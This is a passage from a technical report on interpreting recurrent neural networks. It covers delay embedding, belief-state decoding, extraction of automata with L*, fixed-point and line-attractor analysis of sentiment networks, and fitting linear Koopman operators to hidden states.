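This condition is stronger than necessary. Rearranging the update rule gives y_k = h_{k+1} − W h_k − b, so two successive hidden states determine the input between them, whatever W is. If the stacked inputs determine the source state, then so do the stacked hidden states. The size of W does affect sensitivity to noise. The condition number limits how much relative errors can grow between the stacked inputs and the stacked hidden states, and Ng and Kutz show that it stays bounded however long the stacks are when σ_max is below 1. For one unit with weight w, the bound is (1 + |w|)/(1 −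 |w|), which is 19 for w = 0.9 and 199 for w = 0.99, so it is weakest for units with long memories.

Stacking consecutive hidden states helps when single states merge, though none of this makes a single hidden state an embedding. The one-unit rotation network gives h = 0.8 at both 0° and 53°, but one step earlier its hidden state was −0.4 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, so the pair of values separates the two angles. Ng and Kutz leave nonlinear networks to future work. For a vanilla RNN with tanh, the analyst can undo the tanh and then rearrange in the same way, as long as the input matrix is one-to-one and the units are not so close to ±1 that rounding destroys the information. Gated networks cannot be inverted so simply.

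### An experiment with the Lorenz system

In *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024) tested whether trained sequence models recover variables they never receive. They simulated 2,000 trajectories of the Lorenz system, each 600 steps long, dropped the first 100 steps and added noise with variance 0.1. The models received only x and learned to predict its next value.

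They compared a small GPT-type transformer with a linear recurrent unit, a state-space model whose state follows a linear update, with nonlinear layers before and after it. Both kinds of model had a single sequence layer. For each kind, they trained about 25 networks at each of four sizes between 10 and 100, and analysed only those that beat a forecast that repeats the last value.

To measure recovery, Ostrow and colleagues trained both linear decoders and small neural networks to predict y and z from the output of the sequence layer. They scored these decoders on test data by R², the share of a variable's variance that the decoder accounts for. They also found each point's 20 nearest neighbours among the layer outputs and its 20 nearest among the true three-dimensional states, and computed the fraction that the two lists shared. This fraction should be high if the layer outputs form an embedding,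 because an embedding keeps nearby points together.

The linear recurrent unit did well on all these measures before any training, and training improved it further. The transformers started much worse and gradually approached it. Networks that recovered the source's state better also tended to predict x better, with correlations of 0.76 for nonlinear decoding, 0.64 for neighbour overlap and 0.56 for linear decoding. These figures appear to pool both architectures, so some of the correlation may reflect only the difference between them.

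The recurrent model starts well, roughly as the theorem on random linear networks would lead us to expect, because its update matrix begins as a diagonal matrix with random complex eigenvalues, which are almost surely all different. Someone who decoded only from the trained recurrent models would find y and z and might credit training with information that was largely there before it.

Ostrow and colleagues also trained feed-forward networks on windows of past x values from this source, and these predicted about as well as the linear recurrent units. When they raised the noise variance from 0 to 0.1, the recurrent units' error grew by a larger percentage than the transformer's.

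### Random sources and belief states

For text, the deterministic source state is an entire text with a pointer at the current word. No hidden state can determine it, because the network has read only up to the pointer, and two texts can be identical up to that word and differ afterwards. The embedding theorems do not apply, since they require a smooth, finite-dimensional space. It is more reasonable to require that the hidden state carry all the information in the preceding words that helps predict the words that follow.

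For a hidden Markov source, this can be made exact. Such a source moves at random among a finite list of states and emits a symbol at each step, and an observer sees only the symbols. The belief state is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer, who knows the source's rules, assigns to its states after seeing the symbols so far. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* gives the update on seeing a symbol x as

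η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**).

Here η is the current belief written as a row, T^(x) holds the probabilities of moving between states while emitting x, and **1** is a column of ones. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) also describes the belief-state geometry, which is formed by plotting the belief after every possible sequence as a point.

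For example, a source might have two states, A and B. It emits 1 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and otherwise emits 0. After each symbol, it switches state with probability 0.1. An observer who initially gives the source a 50% probability of being in A raises this to 74% after seeing a 1. A second 1 raises it to about 84%, while a 0 lowers it to about 43%. Seeing the 0 before the 1 gives about 57%, so the order of the symbols matters as well as their number.

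The belief follows an update rule of the same form as a recurrent network's, with the symbols as inputs. When the belief in A, b, is 0.74, the next symbol is 1 with probability 0.644, and the expected next belief is 0.644 × 0.835 + 0.356 × 0.433 ≈ 0.692. The expected distance from 0.5 shrinks from 0.24 to 0.192, a factor of 0.8, and this factor is the same for any starting belief. So b − 0.5 is an eigenfunction of the stochastic Koopman operator with eigenvalue 0.8, which is also an eigenvalue of the source's matrix of switching probabilities. If the belief is a linear function of a network's hidden states, a matrix fitted to those states can in principle recover this eigenvalue.

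*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points to the general reason. Probabilities evolve linearly under the Ruelle–Perron–Frobenius operator, and observables evolve linearly under its dual, the Koopman operator. Duality means that the expected value of a measurement at the next time step is the same whether we evolve the probabilities or the measurement.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) looked for beliefs about the source's state in a transformer trained on Mess3, a source with three hidden states. These beliefs form a fractal in a triangle. A linear projection of the residual stream, the vector that a transformer carries from layer to layer at each position, reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training.

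Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, extended the test to recurrent networks. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, vanilla RNNs and transformers to predict the next symbol in eight-symbol sequences from four sources. Each recurrent network had four layers of 64 units. They then fitted one linear map plus a constant from all 256 activations to the belief, weighting each sequence by its probability.

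Three of the four sources have no hidden Markov model with finitely many states. A short vector and one matrix per symbol can still generate each of them, but the entries are not ordinary probabilities, so the belief also becomes a vector of this more general kind. The "quantum" in the title refers to the mathematics of these vectors, not to the networks, which are ordinary.

Riechers and colleagues report that all four architectures represented the beliefs linearly, while untrained networks gave a poor fit. On one source, Bloch Walk, the error of the transformer and the LSTM fell by more than 80% during training, while the fit to an approximation that uses only the last three symbols stayed poor throughout. These comparisons are better evidence of learning than a high score on a trained network alone.

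However, the final fit used all the sequences, and cross-validation only set the regularisation strength. The resulting risk of overfitting depends on the source. Bloch Walk has four symbols and so up to 87,380 sequences of length one to eight, which leaves little risk for a map with 257 coefficients per belief coordinate. The risk is much greater for FRDN, another of the sources, which has only two symbols and at most 510 such sequences.

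Unfortunately, FRDN is also one of the more informative cases. In the two-state example above, the probability that the next symbol is 1 equals 0.2 + 0.6b, so b must be easy to decode from any network that predicts the next symbol well, even one that represents nothing beyond its own output. With FRDN, the next-symbol probabilities have one free number and the belief has three, so the belief cannot be computed from the prediction alone. A held-out fit on longer FRDN sequences would be a stronger test than any existing test on recurrent networks.

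*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses more demanding controls, but on general-purpose language models instead of recurrent networks. It fits linear decoders to predict the belief from Qwen3.5-9B's activations as the model reads symbols from hidden Markov sources, and scores them on held-out symbols. The decoders fit the true beliefs better than random or shuffled ones. For every source except Mess3, the activations also predict the belief more accurately than the true next-symbol probabilities do. Mess3 has as many symbols as states, so its next-symbol probabilities can fully determine the belief.

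A network trained for a narrower task may carry only part of the belief. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) studied recurrent networks that learn to choose actions without seeing the full state of their surroundings. During training, the hidden states came to share more information with beliefs about variables that mattered for choosing the best action, and less with beliefs about other variables. For such a network, it makes sense to check which source variables the hidden states carry.

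### A decoding check

An analyst can check whether hidden states carry any source variable whose true value she knows at each step. In a simulation, this variable can be a coordinate or a belief. For film reviews, it could be the running count of favourable words minus unfavourable ones.

1. Run the trained network on many sequences, record the hidden states and discard the washout.
2. Set aside whole sequences for testing. Neighbouring steps of one sequence are so alike that a random split of single steps would put near-copies of the test data into the training data.
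3. Fit a linear decoder and a small nonlinear one from the hidden state to the source variable, and compute R² on the test sequences.
4. Do the same for several untrained networks of the same architecture.
5. Do the same for windows of the last k raw inputs, for several values of k, with the same decoders.

If the trained network outperforms the untrained ones, training has made the variable easier to decode. If they perform equally well, the hidden states may still be good measurements of the source, but the analyst cannot call the representation learned. If only the nonlinear decoder succeeds, the information is present but encoded nonlinearly, which is all that an embedding theorem guarantees. A linear operator fitted to the same hidden states may then need extra observables.

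A network that starts from a fixed state computes its hidden state from the inputs, so the hidden state cannot hold more information about the source than the full input history does. A good enough decoder given a long enough window of raw inputs will therefore always match a decoder given the hidden state. If the hidden state gives better results than a short window, this suggests that the network retains information from before the window, while better results than a long window show that the network has put the information into a form that is easier to decode.

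Bhat and Munch (2022), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Partially Observed Dynamical Systems*, show that passing forward an estimate of the unobserved variables can improve a recurrent network's forecasts. The network then has to learn only how the observed and unobserved variables each change in one step, whereas a feed-forward network on a window of raw inputs has to learn many such steps combined into one complicated function. On 50 or 100 points from a two-species population model, the recurrent network forecast significantly better when the hidden layers were small, and its advantage grew with the number of delays.

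A high R² does not prove that f is one-to-one, because f may merge states in a region that the source seldom visits. To check for merging, the analyst can search for pairs of nearly equal hidden states whose source states are far apart. If she does not know the source variables, she can look for nearly equal hidden states with very different successors, like the two cases of h = 0.8 in the rotation example. Such pairs are a sign of merging when the source is deterministic and has little noise. In text, they will occur even without merging, because the next word can differ after the same past, so she has to compare average successors over many similar hidden states.

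## What hidden states permit that inputs and outputs do not

How much an analyst can learn depends on her access to the network. The decoding check needs recorded hidden states, and other questions need more than a recording. Each level of access in the table includes the one above it.

| Access | What the analyst has | What she can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of her choice and the resulting outputs | What the network computes on the inputs she tries, and how long an input affects the output |
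| States-only | Also the hidden states recorded along the way | Which source variables the hidden states carry, and how the states change from step to step |
| Full | Also the update function, its derivatives and the weights | Where the network settles, how it behaves from states it has never visited, and whether it uses a given pattern |

Naiman and Azencot call KANN a "white-box" method because it assumes access to the hidden states. In this report's terms, it is a states-only method, and it discards the inputs although they are also available at that level. It needs the network only to turn a modified hidden state into an output, through the readout or another decoder.

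### Learning an automaton from outputs

Black-box access permits more analysis than one might expect. The standard tool is Angluin's L* algorithm (1987), which builds a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a finite list of states. Each symbol in a word moves the automaton to a next state, and the state it reaches at the end determines whether it accepts the word.

L* defines states purely by outputs. Two words lead to the same state if, whatever ending is added to both, the network either accepts both results or rejects both. Suppose a network reads 0s and 1s and accepts a word when the number of 1s is a multiple of three. An analyst who does not know this rule could proceed as follows.

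1. She finds that the network accepts the empty word, rejects 1 and 11, and ignores 0s. The simplest automaton that fits has two states: it accepts until the first 1 and rejects from then on.
2. She looks for a word on which the automaton and the network disagree, and finds 111, which the network accepts.
3. She looks for an ending that explains the disagreement. Adding a 1 to the word 1 gives a rejected word, while adding a 1 to 11 gives an accepted one, so these two words cannot lead to the same state.

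| Word | Verdict | Verdict after adding a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject |
| 1 | reject | reject |
| 11 | reject | accept |
| 111 | accept | reject |

The table now has three different rows, and the last row repeats the first. The automaton therefore has three states in a cycle, which is correct.

Step 2 is the hard part because, however many words the analyst tests, the network and the automaton may still disagree on a longer one. She can rule this out only if she knows an upper limit on the number of states the network needs.

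Delay embedding applies a similar idea to networks with continuous outputs. By Takens' theorem, enough successive outputs of a synchronised network generically determine the source state. But they reveal little about how the network arranges its hidden states, because the outputs of many different networks driven by the same source would also determine that state.

### Finding disagreements with and without hidden states

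*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses hidden states to make step 2 easier. The method starts with the whole space of hidden states as a single cell, which it divides as needed, and follows words through the network and the L* automaton side by side. Sometimes two words reach the same cell but different states of the automaton. The automata L* builds have no redundant states, so some ending must lead to acceptance from one state and rejection from the other. The method adds that ending to both words and runs them through the network. Either the automaton is wrong about one of them, which gives a counterexample, or the cell is too coarse and the method splits it.

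The hidden states are used only to choose which words to test. The network's output on each word determines whether it is a counterexample, so every counterexample is genuine. The network reaches all the hidden states involved on actual words, so states-only access is enough.

Weiss and colleagues compared this method with random testing on the same two networks, a GRU and an LSTM. They had trained both networks to recognise balanced parentheses in words made of 26 letters and the two parentheses. Both methods used L* with a 400-second time limit. The random tester drew up to 1,000 words of each length.

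| Network | Source of counterexamples | Agreement with the network on its training set | Deepest nesting learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Hidden states | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random words | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Hidden states | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random words | 94.19% | 3 |

For the GRU, the hidden-state method found ten counterexamples, each within 11 seconds. One was an unbalanced word that the network wrongly accepted, although it had classified its whole training set of about 44,600 words correctly. Random testing found two counterexamples, and the second took over 32 seconds.

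A second comparison used an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses, with perfect accuracy on 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words. The hidden-state method soon found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net", while random testing found no errors in 400 seconds. Neither approach produced a usable automaton. After 178 seconds, the hidden-state method had built one with 134 states, but its accuracy was close to chance.

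These differences are large, but uniformly random words are a weak baseline. A random six-symbol word over this alphabet is "((()))" about once in 480 million draws. A black-box tester, which sees no hidden states, can do much better by using the automaton it already has. Suppose the automaton handles nesting to depth 2, with one state for each depth from 0 to 2 and a fourth from which it rejects everything. Each test starts with a known word that leads to one of the four states, adds two random symbols, and ends with nothing, ")" or "))". The test that combines "((", "()" and "))" shows that the network handles a third level, and it comes up about once in 9,400 tests.

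In 2022, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues used black-box testing in which the learned model guides the choice of tests (*Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*). They found counterexamples to automata that other extraction methods had produced, and their own automata described the networks more accurately. Since most earlier methods divide up the hidden states, this is decent evidence that access to hidden states matters less here than a good choice of tests.

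Hidden states can also mislead. In one of 54 experiments on small random languages, the method of Weiss and colleagues stopped too early and accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. (In 36 of the 54 it recovered exactly the language on which they had trained the network.) They also tried older methods that build the automaton directly from hidden states:

- Cutting each unit's range in half gave automata that often had more than 60,000 states and were still incomplete after 1,000 seconds.
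- Grouping the hidden states into up to 100 clusters gave, for the parentheses networks, automata that only roughly followed the rule to depth 3. For the email network, it gave an automaton that rejected every word.

Even the cells from their own method often produced a less accurate automaton than L* did. They suspect this is because L* also compares what happens after many different endings.

Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud use L* with hyperplanes that divide the hidden-state space. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) compare L* with KV, another query algorithm, which needs one round for each state of the final automaton. L* needs fewer rounds and depends less on testing, but KV makes it easier to stop early when no finite automaton fits, which may have been true of the email network.

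Neither approach extends easily to prose. L* has to try every symbol after every state, so with a vocabulary of 90,000 words, even three states and two endings require about 540,000 queries. An analyst would first have to merge words into a few classes, such as favourable, unfavourable and neutral. *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) discusses what level of abstraction would make extraction feasible for natural language.

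### What no choice of inputs can reveal

Some facts about a network never reach its outputs. Take a network with two hidden units, x₁ and x₂, and one input, u:

x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + u
x₂′ = 0.9x₂ + u
output = x₁

The second unit affects neither the output nor the first unit, so for any input, the outputs match those of a network with only the first unit. Recorded hidden states show the second unit immediately. The table shows the network's response to a single input of 1, with no input afterwards.

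| Steps after the input | x₁ (the output) | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.590 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.349 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.122 |

The hidden states hold information about an input for much longer than the output depends on it. An analyst who estimates the network's memory from its hidden states alone would overestimate how long inputs affect the output.

Control engineers call x₂ unobservable. Delay embedding fails here too, because reading out x₁ alone is one of the exceptions that the word "generic" excludes. Change the output to x₁ + 0.001x₂, and two successive outputs, y₀ and then y₁ with no input in between, determine x₂:

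x₂ = (y₁ − 0.5y₀) / 0.0004.

But an error of 0.001 in each output could then shift the estimate of x₂ by as much as 3.75. In practice, a unit that affects the output can be almost as hard to recover from it as one that has no effect.

Two networks can also have identical input-output behaviour but differ internally. Some of these differences come only from relabelling, such as renumbering the units of a vanilla RNN or reversing the sign of a tanh unit along with all its incoming and outgoing weights. These changes do not affect the eigenvalues at any fixed point.

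Other differences between networks' hidden states are real, even though the outputs do not show them. For example, the network that counts 1s modulo three accepts the same words as one that counts them modulo six and accepts when the count is 0 or 3, so L* returns the same three-state automaton for both. When both read only 1s, however, the first network's hidden state repeats every three steps and the second's every six. A linear operator for the second cycle can have eigenvalues that describe a 60° rotation, which the first cycle cannot produce.

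### Finding and reading fixed points

Recorded hidden states cover only the paths the network took. With full access to the network, the analyst can also examine where the network would go from any state. The usual method is Sussillo and Barak's fixed-point analysis, which studies the network with its input held constant, normally at zero.

1. Take a random sample of the hidden states that the network visits on real data. Starting from visited states makes it more likely that the search will find fixed points that matter for the task.
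2. From each one, adjust h to minimise q(h) = (1/N)|h − F(h, 0)|², where N is the number of hidden units. At a fixed point q is zero. Where q is very small but not zero, the hidden state moves slowly, and analysts often treat such slow points in the same way.
3. At each point h*, compute two matrices of derivatives of F, called Jacobians. The recurrent Jacobian J_rec gives the effect of a small change in the hidden state, and the input Jacobian J_inp gives the effect of a small input. Together they give the linear approximation

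   h_t − h* ≈ J_rec (h_{t−1} − h*) + J_inp x_t.
4. Read the eigenvalues of J_rec, which give the rate at which each pattern fades or grows near h*.

For example, the single-unit network h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + x_t) has three fixed points when its input is zero: 0 and approximately ±0.957. At a fixed point, the derivative of the update with respect to the hidden state is 2(1 − h²), which is 2 at the origin and about 0.17 at the other two. Small deviations from the origin therefore double at each step, while those from ±0.957 die out quickly, so the network settles at one of the outer points. An input of −2 moves it from 0.957 to about −0.08, and it then drifts to −0.957. The network therefore stores one bit, which a strong enough input can flip.

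The Hartman–Grobman theorem gives this method some mathematical support. It guarantees that the linear approximation behaves qualitatively like the nonlinear system near a fixed point, as long as no eigenvalue has size exactly 1. But a network would need an eigenvalue of 1 to hold a number indefinitely, so the guarantee does not cover that case. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, note this gap but report that it has not seemed to cause major problems in practice.

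### Line attractors in sentiment networks

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied fixed-point analysis to networks that classify texts as positive or negative. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, vanilla RNNs and update gate RNNs (a simpler gated design) on three datasets: 50,000 IMDB film reviews, 500,000 Yelp reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They analysed the best network for each of the twelve combinations of architecture and dataset.

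Their main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in its hidden states over 1,000 test reviews, far fewer than before training. When they started the network from states it had visited and ran it without input, its hidden state nearly stopped changing within a few steps. They then searched for fixed points and found about 500 with q below 10⁻⁸. These lay close to a curve running roughly in the direction that the readout measures. At each point, one eigenvalue was close to 1 and most of the others were well below it.

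This arrangement is called a line attractor. The hidden state moves quickly towards the line and then hardly moves along it unless a favourable word pushes it one way or an unfavourable word pushes it the other, so its position on the line works as a running score.

The eigenvectors explain how a word changes the score. Write r for an eigenvector of J_rec with eigenvalue λ, and ℓ for the matching left eigenvector, a row vector with ℓJ_rec = λℓ, scaled so that ℓr = 1. After k further steps, a word x contributes

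λᵏ r (ℓ J_inp x)

through this pattern. The number in brackets is how much of the word enters the pattern, r is the direction in which it moves the hidden state, and λᵏ is the fraction that remains. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the bracketed number was positive for one kind of sentiment word, negative for the other and near zero for neutral words, and that r pointed along the line.

An eigenvalue λ gives a time constant, τ = 1/|log|λ||, which is the number of steps in which a pattern falls to about 37% of its size. The memory horizon with a threshold of 0.01 is 4.6 times as long. In the network for Yelp reviews, the slowest pattern had a time constant of around 1,000 words and the next two around 100. An average review has about 175 words, so about 84% of the opening word's contribution to the slowest pattern remains at the end, compared with about 17% for a pattern with a time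 constant of 100.

The result was similar across architectures and datasets, though the vanilla RNN trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. The result also fits the accuracy figures on IMDB, where a model that adds up a weight for each word, ignoring word order, scored 88.5%, higher than all four recurrent networks. Naiman and Azencot later argued that the attracting surface has more than one dimension.

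The linear approximation works well for one step at a time. Using the nearest fixed point, it predicted the next hidden state with an error of about 10% of that state's length. This figure is hard to judge without the error from predicting no change, because a hidden state on a line attractor usually moves little. Over many steps, errors accumulated until the predicted path diverged from the true one, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task came within about 3% of the LSTM, so the failure seems to come from the approximation rather than from a limit on what linear models can do.

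### Negation

A running score cannot explain how a network handles "not bad", because in a linear system the effects of words add up. "Not" would have to change the scores of "good" and "bad" by the same amount, when it should lower the first and raise the second.

Word order affects the accuracy of the gated networks. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of Yelp reviews, and the accuracy of their best network, a GRU, fell by about 4%. The vanilla RNN was not affected. Shuffling needs only black-box access, but finding the mechanism required examining the hidden states.

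The first test used an artificial language with known rules. Its words had scores from −2 to 2, one modifier doubled the score of the next word, and another reversed the signs of the next four. A GRU trained on this language again had a line attractor. Score words moved the hidden state along the line, while modifiers pushed it off the line to a region where the network responded differently to the next word. The state stayed off the line for one step after the doubling word and four steps after the negating word, which matches the number of words each modifier affects.

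To find such words in Yelp reviews, they measured changes in the input Jacobian, which describes how each possible next word would move the hidden state. They computed it at a point on the line and again after the network had read one of the 10,000 most common words. Most words hardly changed it, but "not", "never", "very" and "definitely" changed it substantially, as did some less obvious words, such as "two" and "poisoning".

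Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance in the states these modifiers produced. Negators were at one end of the plane defined by these directions, and intensifiers were at the other. After a modifier, the hidden state returned to the line within 5 to 10 words, with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words along the two directions.

These excursions did not appear in the two directions of greatest variance over ordinary reviews. Analysts often begin by keeping only a few such directions, and could therefore discard the mechanism for negation.

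Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also tested their account by building it into the much simpler word-adding model. They added modifiers whose effects fade over the following words, and gave extra weight to the beginning and end of a review. The model's accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. This shows that the mechanism can produce nearly the GRU's accuracy, although a different mechanism might do the same.

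### Covering states away from the fixed points

After "not", the hidden state is some distance from any point on the line, and fixed-point analysis does not determine which linear approximation to use there. The Jacobian switching linear dynamical system of Smith and colleagues is designed to solve this problem. It adds a second, small network E that takes the current state and returns a nearby expansion point e, and then uses the linear approximation at that point:

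a_t − e = J_rec(e) (a_{t−1} − e) + J_inp(e) x_t,  with e = E(a_{t−1}).

Here a_t is the model's own state, which should stay close to the hidden state h_t. The equation is linear for a fixed e, but e can change at every step, so the model can switch among any number of linear systems.

Smith and colleagues train E and the recurrent network together. The training penalises task errors by either system, any gap between a_t and h_t, and any movement of the recurrent network's state at the expansion points. This last penalty pushes the expansion points towards true fixed points.

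One test used a GRU with 100 units that had to remember the latest signal, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. The switching model ran for whole trials on its own predictions, yet had a smaller error than the standard method, which started each prediction from the true hidden state. In another task, the network received an instruction to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. The switching model found a separate line attractor for each instruction.

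However, joint training can change the network under study. In the memory task, it produced different fixed points from those of a GRU trained in the usual way, even when Smith and colleagues started with the weights of a GRU that had already learned the task. In the adding task, they saw no dramatic change. The method therefore suits someone who is designing a network and wants it to be easy to analyse. It is riskier for a network already in use, because the analyst may end up describing a different network.

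### Whether the network uses a pattern

A pattern in the hidden states may play no part in producing the output. In the two-unit example, the output does not depend on x₂. But if the inputs are independent random numbers with mean zero, x₂ accounts for about 80% of the hidden state's total variance, and its correlation with the output is about 0.69 because both units respond to the same inputs. Almost any summary of the recordings would therefore make x₂ look important.

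In this example, an analyst could still tell from recordings alone which unit the readout uses, because regressing the output on both units gives a weight of 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. But if a third unit followed the same rule as x₁ and started from the same value, it would equal x₁ at every step for every input, and no recording could show which of the two the readout uses. The analyst would have to set one of them to a different value and see whether the output changes.

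Real networks rarely contain units that are exact copies of each other, but their hidden states are often nearly as redundant. If two or three directions account for most of the variance, many units are nearly determined by the others. Under generalised synchronisation, the settled hidden state is a function of the source's state. All settled hidden states then lie in the image of that function, and recordings of them don't show how the network would behave elsewhere.

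An intervention changes the hidden state and then lets the network continue, which requires full access to the network. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did this for negation by removing, at every step, the part of the hidden state that lay in the plane of modifiers. The network then stopped handling modifiers properly but continued to add up favourable and unfavourable words. This is much stronger evidence that the network uses the plane than the observation that "not" moves the hidden state into it.

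They also tested the starting state, which had a large component in the same plane and seemed to give extra weight to the first words of a review. Removing that component lowered test accuracy by 0.17%, or 68 reviews, while removing a random plane had no effect. The random plane is a rather weak control because removing it barely changes the state. In a hidden state of 256 numbers, for example, a random plane contains on average less than 1% of a vector's squared length. A better control would remove an equally large component in some other direction.

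Hidden-state analysis sometimes suggests an intervention that requires access only to inputs and outputs. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo saw that a sentiment word has a large initial effect on the readout, then a smaller one after about 50 steps. Words near the end of a review should therefore count for more. To remove this advantage, they added 50 padding symbols after each review. The network misclassified 20 more test reviews, a real but tiny effect.

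Naiman and Azencot apply the readout to one component of a hidden state, which is a more limited test. It shows how the component affects the output at that step, but not how it affects later steps through the update function. This limitation is critical for negation because the plane of modifiers is perpendicular to the line attractor, and the readout measures position roughly along that line. The component that "not" adds should therefore barely change the readout when the word appears, even though it changes how the network scores the next word.

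## Fitting a linear operator to hidden states and testing the fit

Naiman and Azencot derive the components they pass to the readout from the fitted operator C, so the components are only as trustworthy as the fit. Fitting C is one linear regression and takes seconds. Choosing which hidden states to include and judging whether the fitted operator predicts anything are harder.

### The KANN procedure

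1. Run the trained network on s sequences of n steps and save every hidden state. With k units this gives a block of s × n × k numbers. The slice H_t is a matrix with one row for each sequence and one column for each unit.
2. Choose a basis. Stack all the hidden states as the rows of one tall matrix and compute its singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much of the states' total squared length they account for. Keep the first r directions as the columns of a matrix B. The hidden states in the new coordinates are H̃_t = H_t B.
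3. Find the matrix C that minimises

   Σ_t |H̃_t C − H̃_{t+1}|², with t running from 1 to n − 1.
4. Predict the next hidden states as

   H_{t+1} ≈ H_t B C Bᵀ.

   Here B converts the units into the new coordinates, C moves them one step forward, and Bᵀ converts them back.

The minimization in the third step has a closed-form solution. If each row of a matrix X holds the first member of a transition, and the same row of a matrix Y holds the second, then C = X⁺Y, where X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X.

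For the film-review network, 64 reviews of 1,000 steps give 63,936 transitions for fitting at most 256 unknowns in each column of C. Naiman and Azencot seem to have cut very little from what they call a truncated decomposition. For the heartbeat network, which has 64 units, they discuss eigenvectors numbered as high as 59.

### A fit by hand

Suppose a network with two units passes through the hidden states (1, 0), (0.8, 0.1) and (0.65, 0.16). We can skip the change of basis and ask for a C that satisfies both transitions:

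(1, 0) C = (0.8, 0.1)
(0.8, 0.1) C = (0.65, 0.16)

The first line is the top row of C. Subtracting 0.8 times the first line from the second leaves (0, 0.1) C = (0.01, 0.08), so the bottom row is (0.1, 0.8):

```
C  =  [ 0.8  0.1 ]
      [ 0.1  0.8 ]
```

C multiplies the direction (1, 1) by 0.9 and the direction (1, −1) by 0.7, so these are its eigenvalues. The starting state is half of each direction, and after t steps the hidden state is

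½ · 0.9ᵗ (1, 1) + ½ · 0.7ᵗ (1, −1).

C has four entries and two transitions supply four equations, so almost any three states would fit exactly. The perfect fit here is therefore not evidence that the hidden states evolve linearly. The first test is the fourth state, which C predicts to be (0.536, 0.193).

Even on new data, a small error may not show that the operator has captured the dynamics, because a prediction made without any knowledge of them can also have a small error. The persistence baseline, for example, predicts that each hidden state will equal the one before it. Naiman and Azencot measure error as the squared distance between the predicted and true states, divided by the squared length of the true state. On this measure, persistence has an error of 0.05/0.65 = 0.077 for the first transition and 0.0261/0.4481 = 0.058 for the second, or about 0.07 on average.

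### Dynamic mode decomposition and its extended form

KANN is a variant of dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), the method that Schmid introduced for fluid flows. DMD writes each snapshot of the system as a column and looks for a matrix A with Y ≈ AX. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, give the usual recipe. Decompose X into UΣVᵀ, keep the r largest singular values, and form the small matrix

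Ã = Uᵀ Y V Σ⁻¹.

The eigenvalues of Ã approximate those of the Koopman operator, and its eigenvectors, converted back to the original coordinates, are the DMD modes. KANN's C is the transpose of Ã, except that the data used to compute the basis differ slightly. Transposing a matrix does not change its eigenvalues.

DMD uses only weighted sums of the recorded numbers, while extended DMD lets the analyst add nonlinear functions of them. *ResKoopNet* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as follows. The analyst picks a dictionary of observables ψ₁, …, ψ_N and evaluates them at both ends of every transition, which gives two matrices, Ψ_X and Ψ_Y. The estimate is K = Ψ_X⁺Ψ_Y, the same regression with more columns. In the first worked example, plain DMD would use only the source's coordinates x and y, while extended DMD could add x², which makes an exact linear description possible.

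As the amount of data grows, extended DMD converges to a projection of the Koopman operator onto the span of the dictionary. This projection gives the best approximation of each dictionary function's value one step later as a linear combination of the dictionary functions. If the span is not closed under the operator, some error remains however long the recording is.

When a network synchronises with its source, plain DMD on the hidden states is equivalent to extended DMD on the source, with the hidden units as the dictionary. Those units were trained for the network's task, so there is no particular reason for their span to be closed under the source's Koopman operator.

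The analyst can enlarge the dictionary, but this requires much more computation and data. For 256 units, a dictionary containing a constant, the units themselves, and all their squares and pairwise products has 33,153 observables. The matrix would have about 1.1 billion entries, and the film-review batch would supply fewer than two transitions for each unknown in a column. Analysts therefore usually reduce the number of directions first, use kernels, which work with similarities between states without listing the observables, or train a second network to choose the dictionary.

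### Choices that change the answer

Choosing r, the number of directions to keep, involves a trade-off. If the second unit's last value in the hand-worked example were 0.17 instead of 0.16, the eigenvalues would change from 0.9 and 0.7 to about 0.96 and 0.74, and the memory horizon of the slower pattern (at a threshold of 0.01) would grow from 44 steps to 118. The estimate is this sensitive because the second unit had only reached 0.1 when the last transition began, so the regression magnifies an error in the next value tenfold. Real hidden states have many such weak directions, since a few directions usually hold most of the variance.

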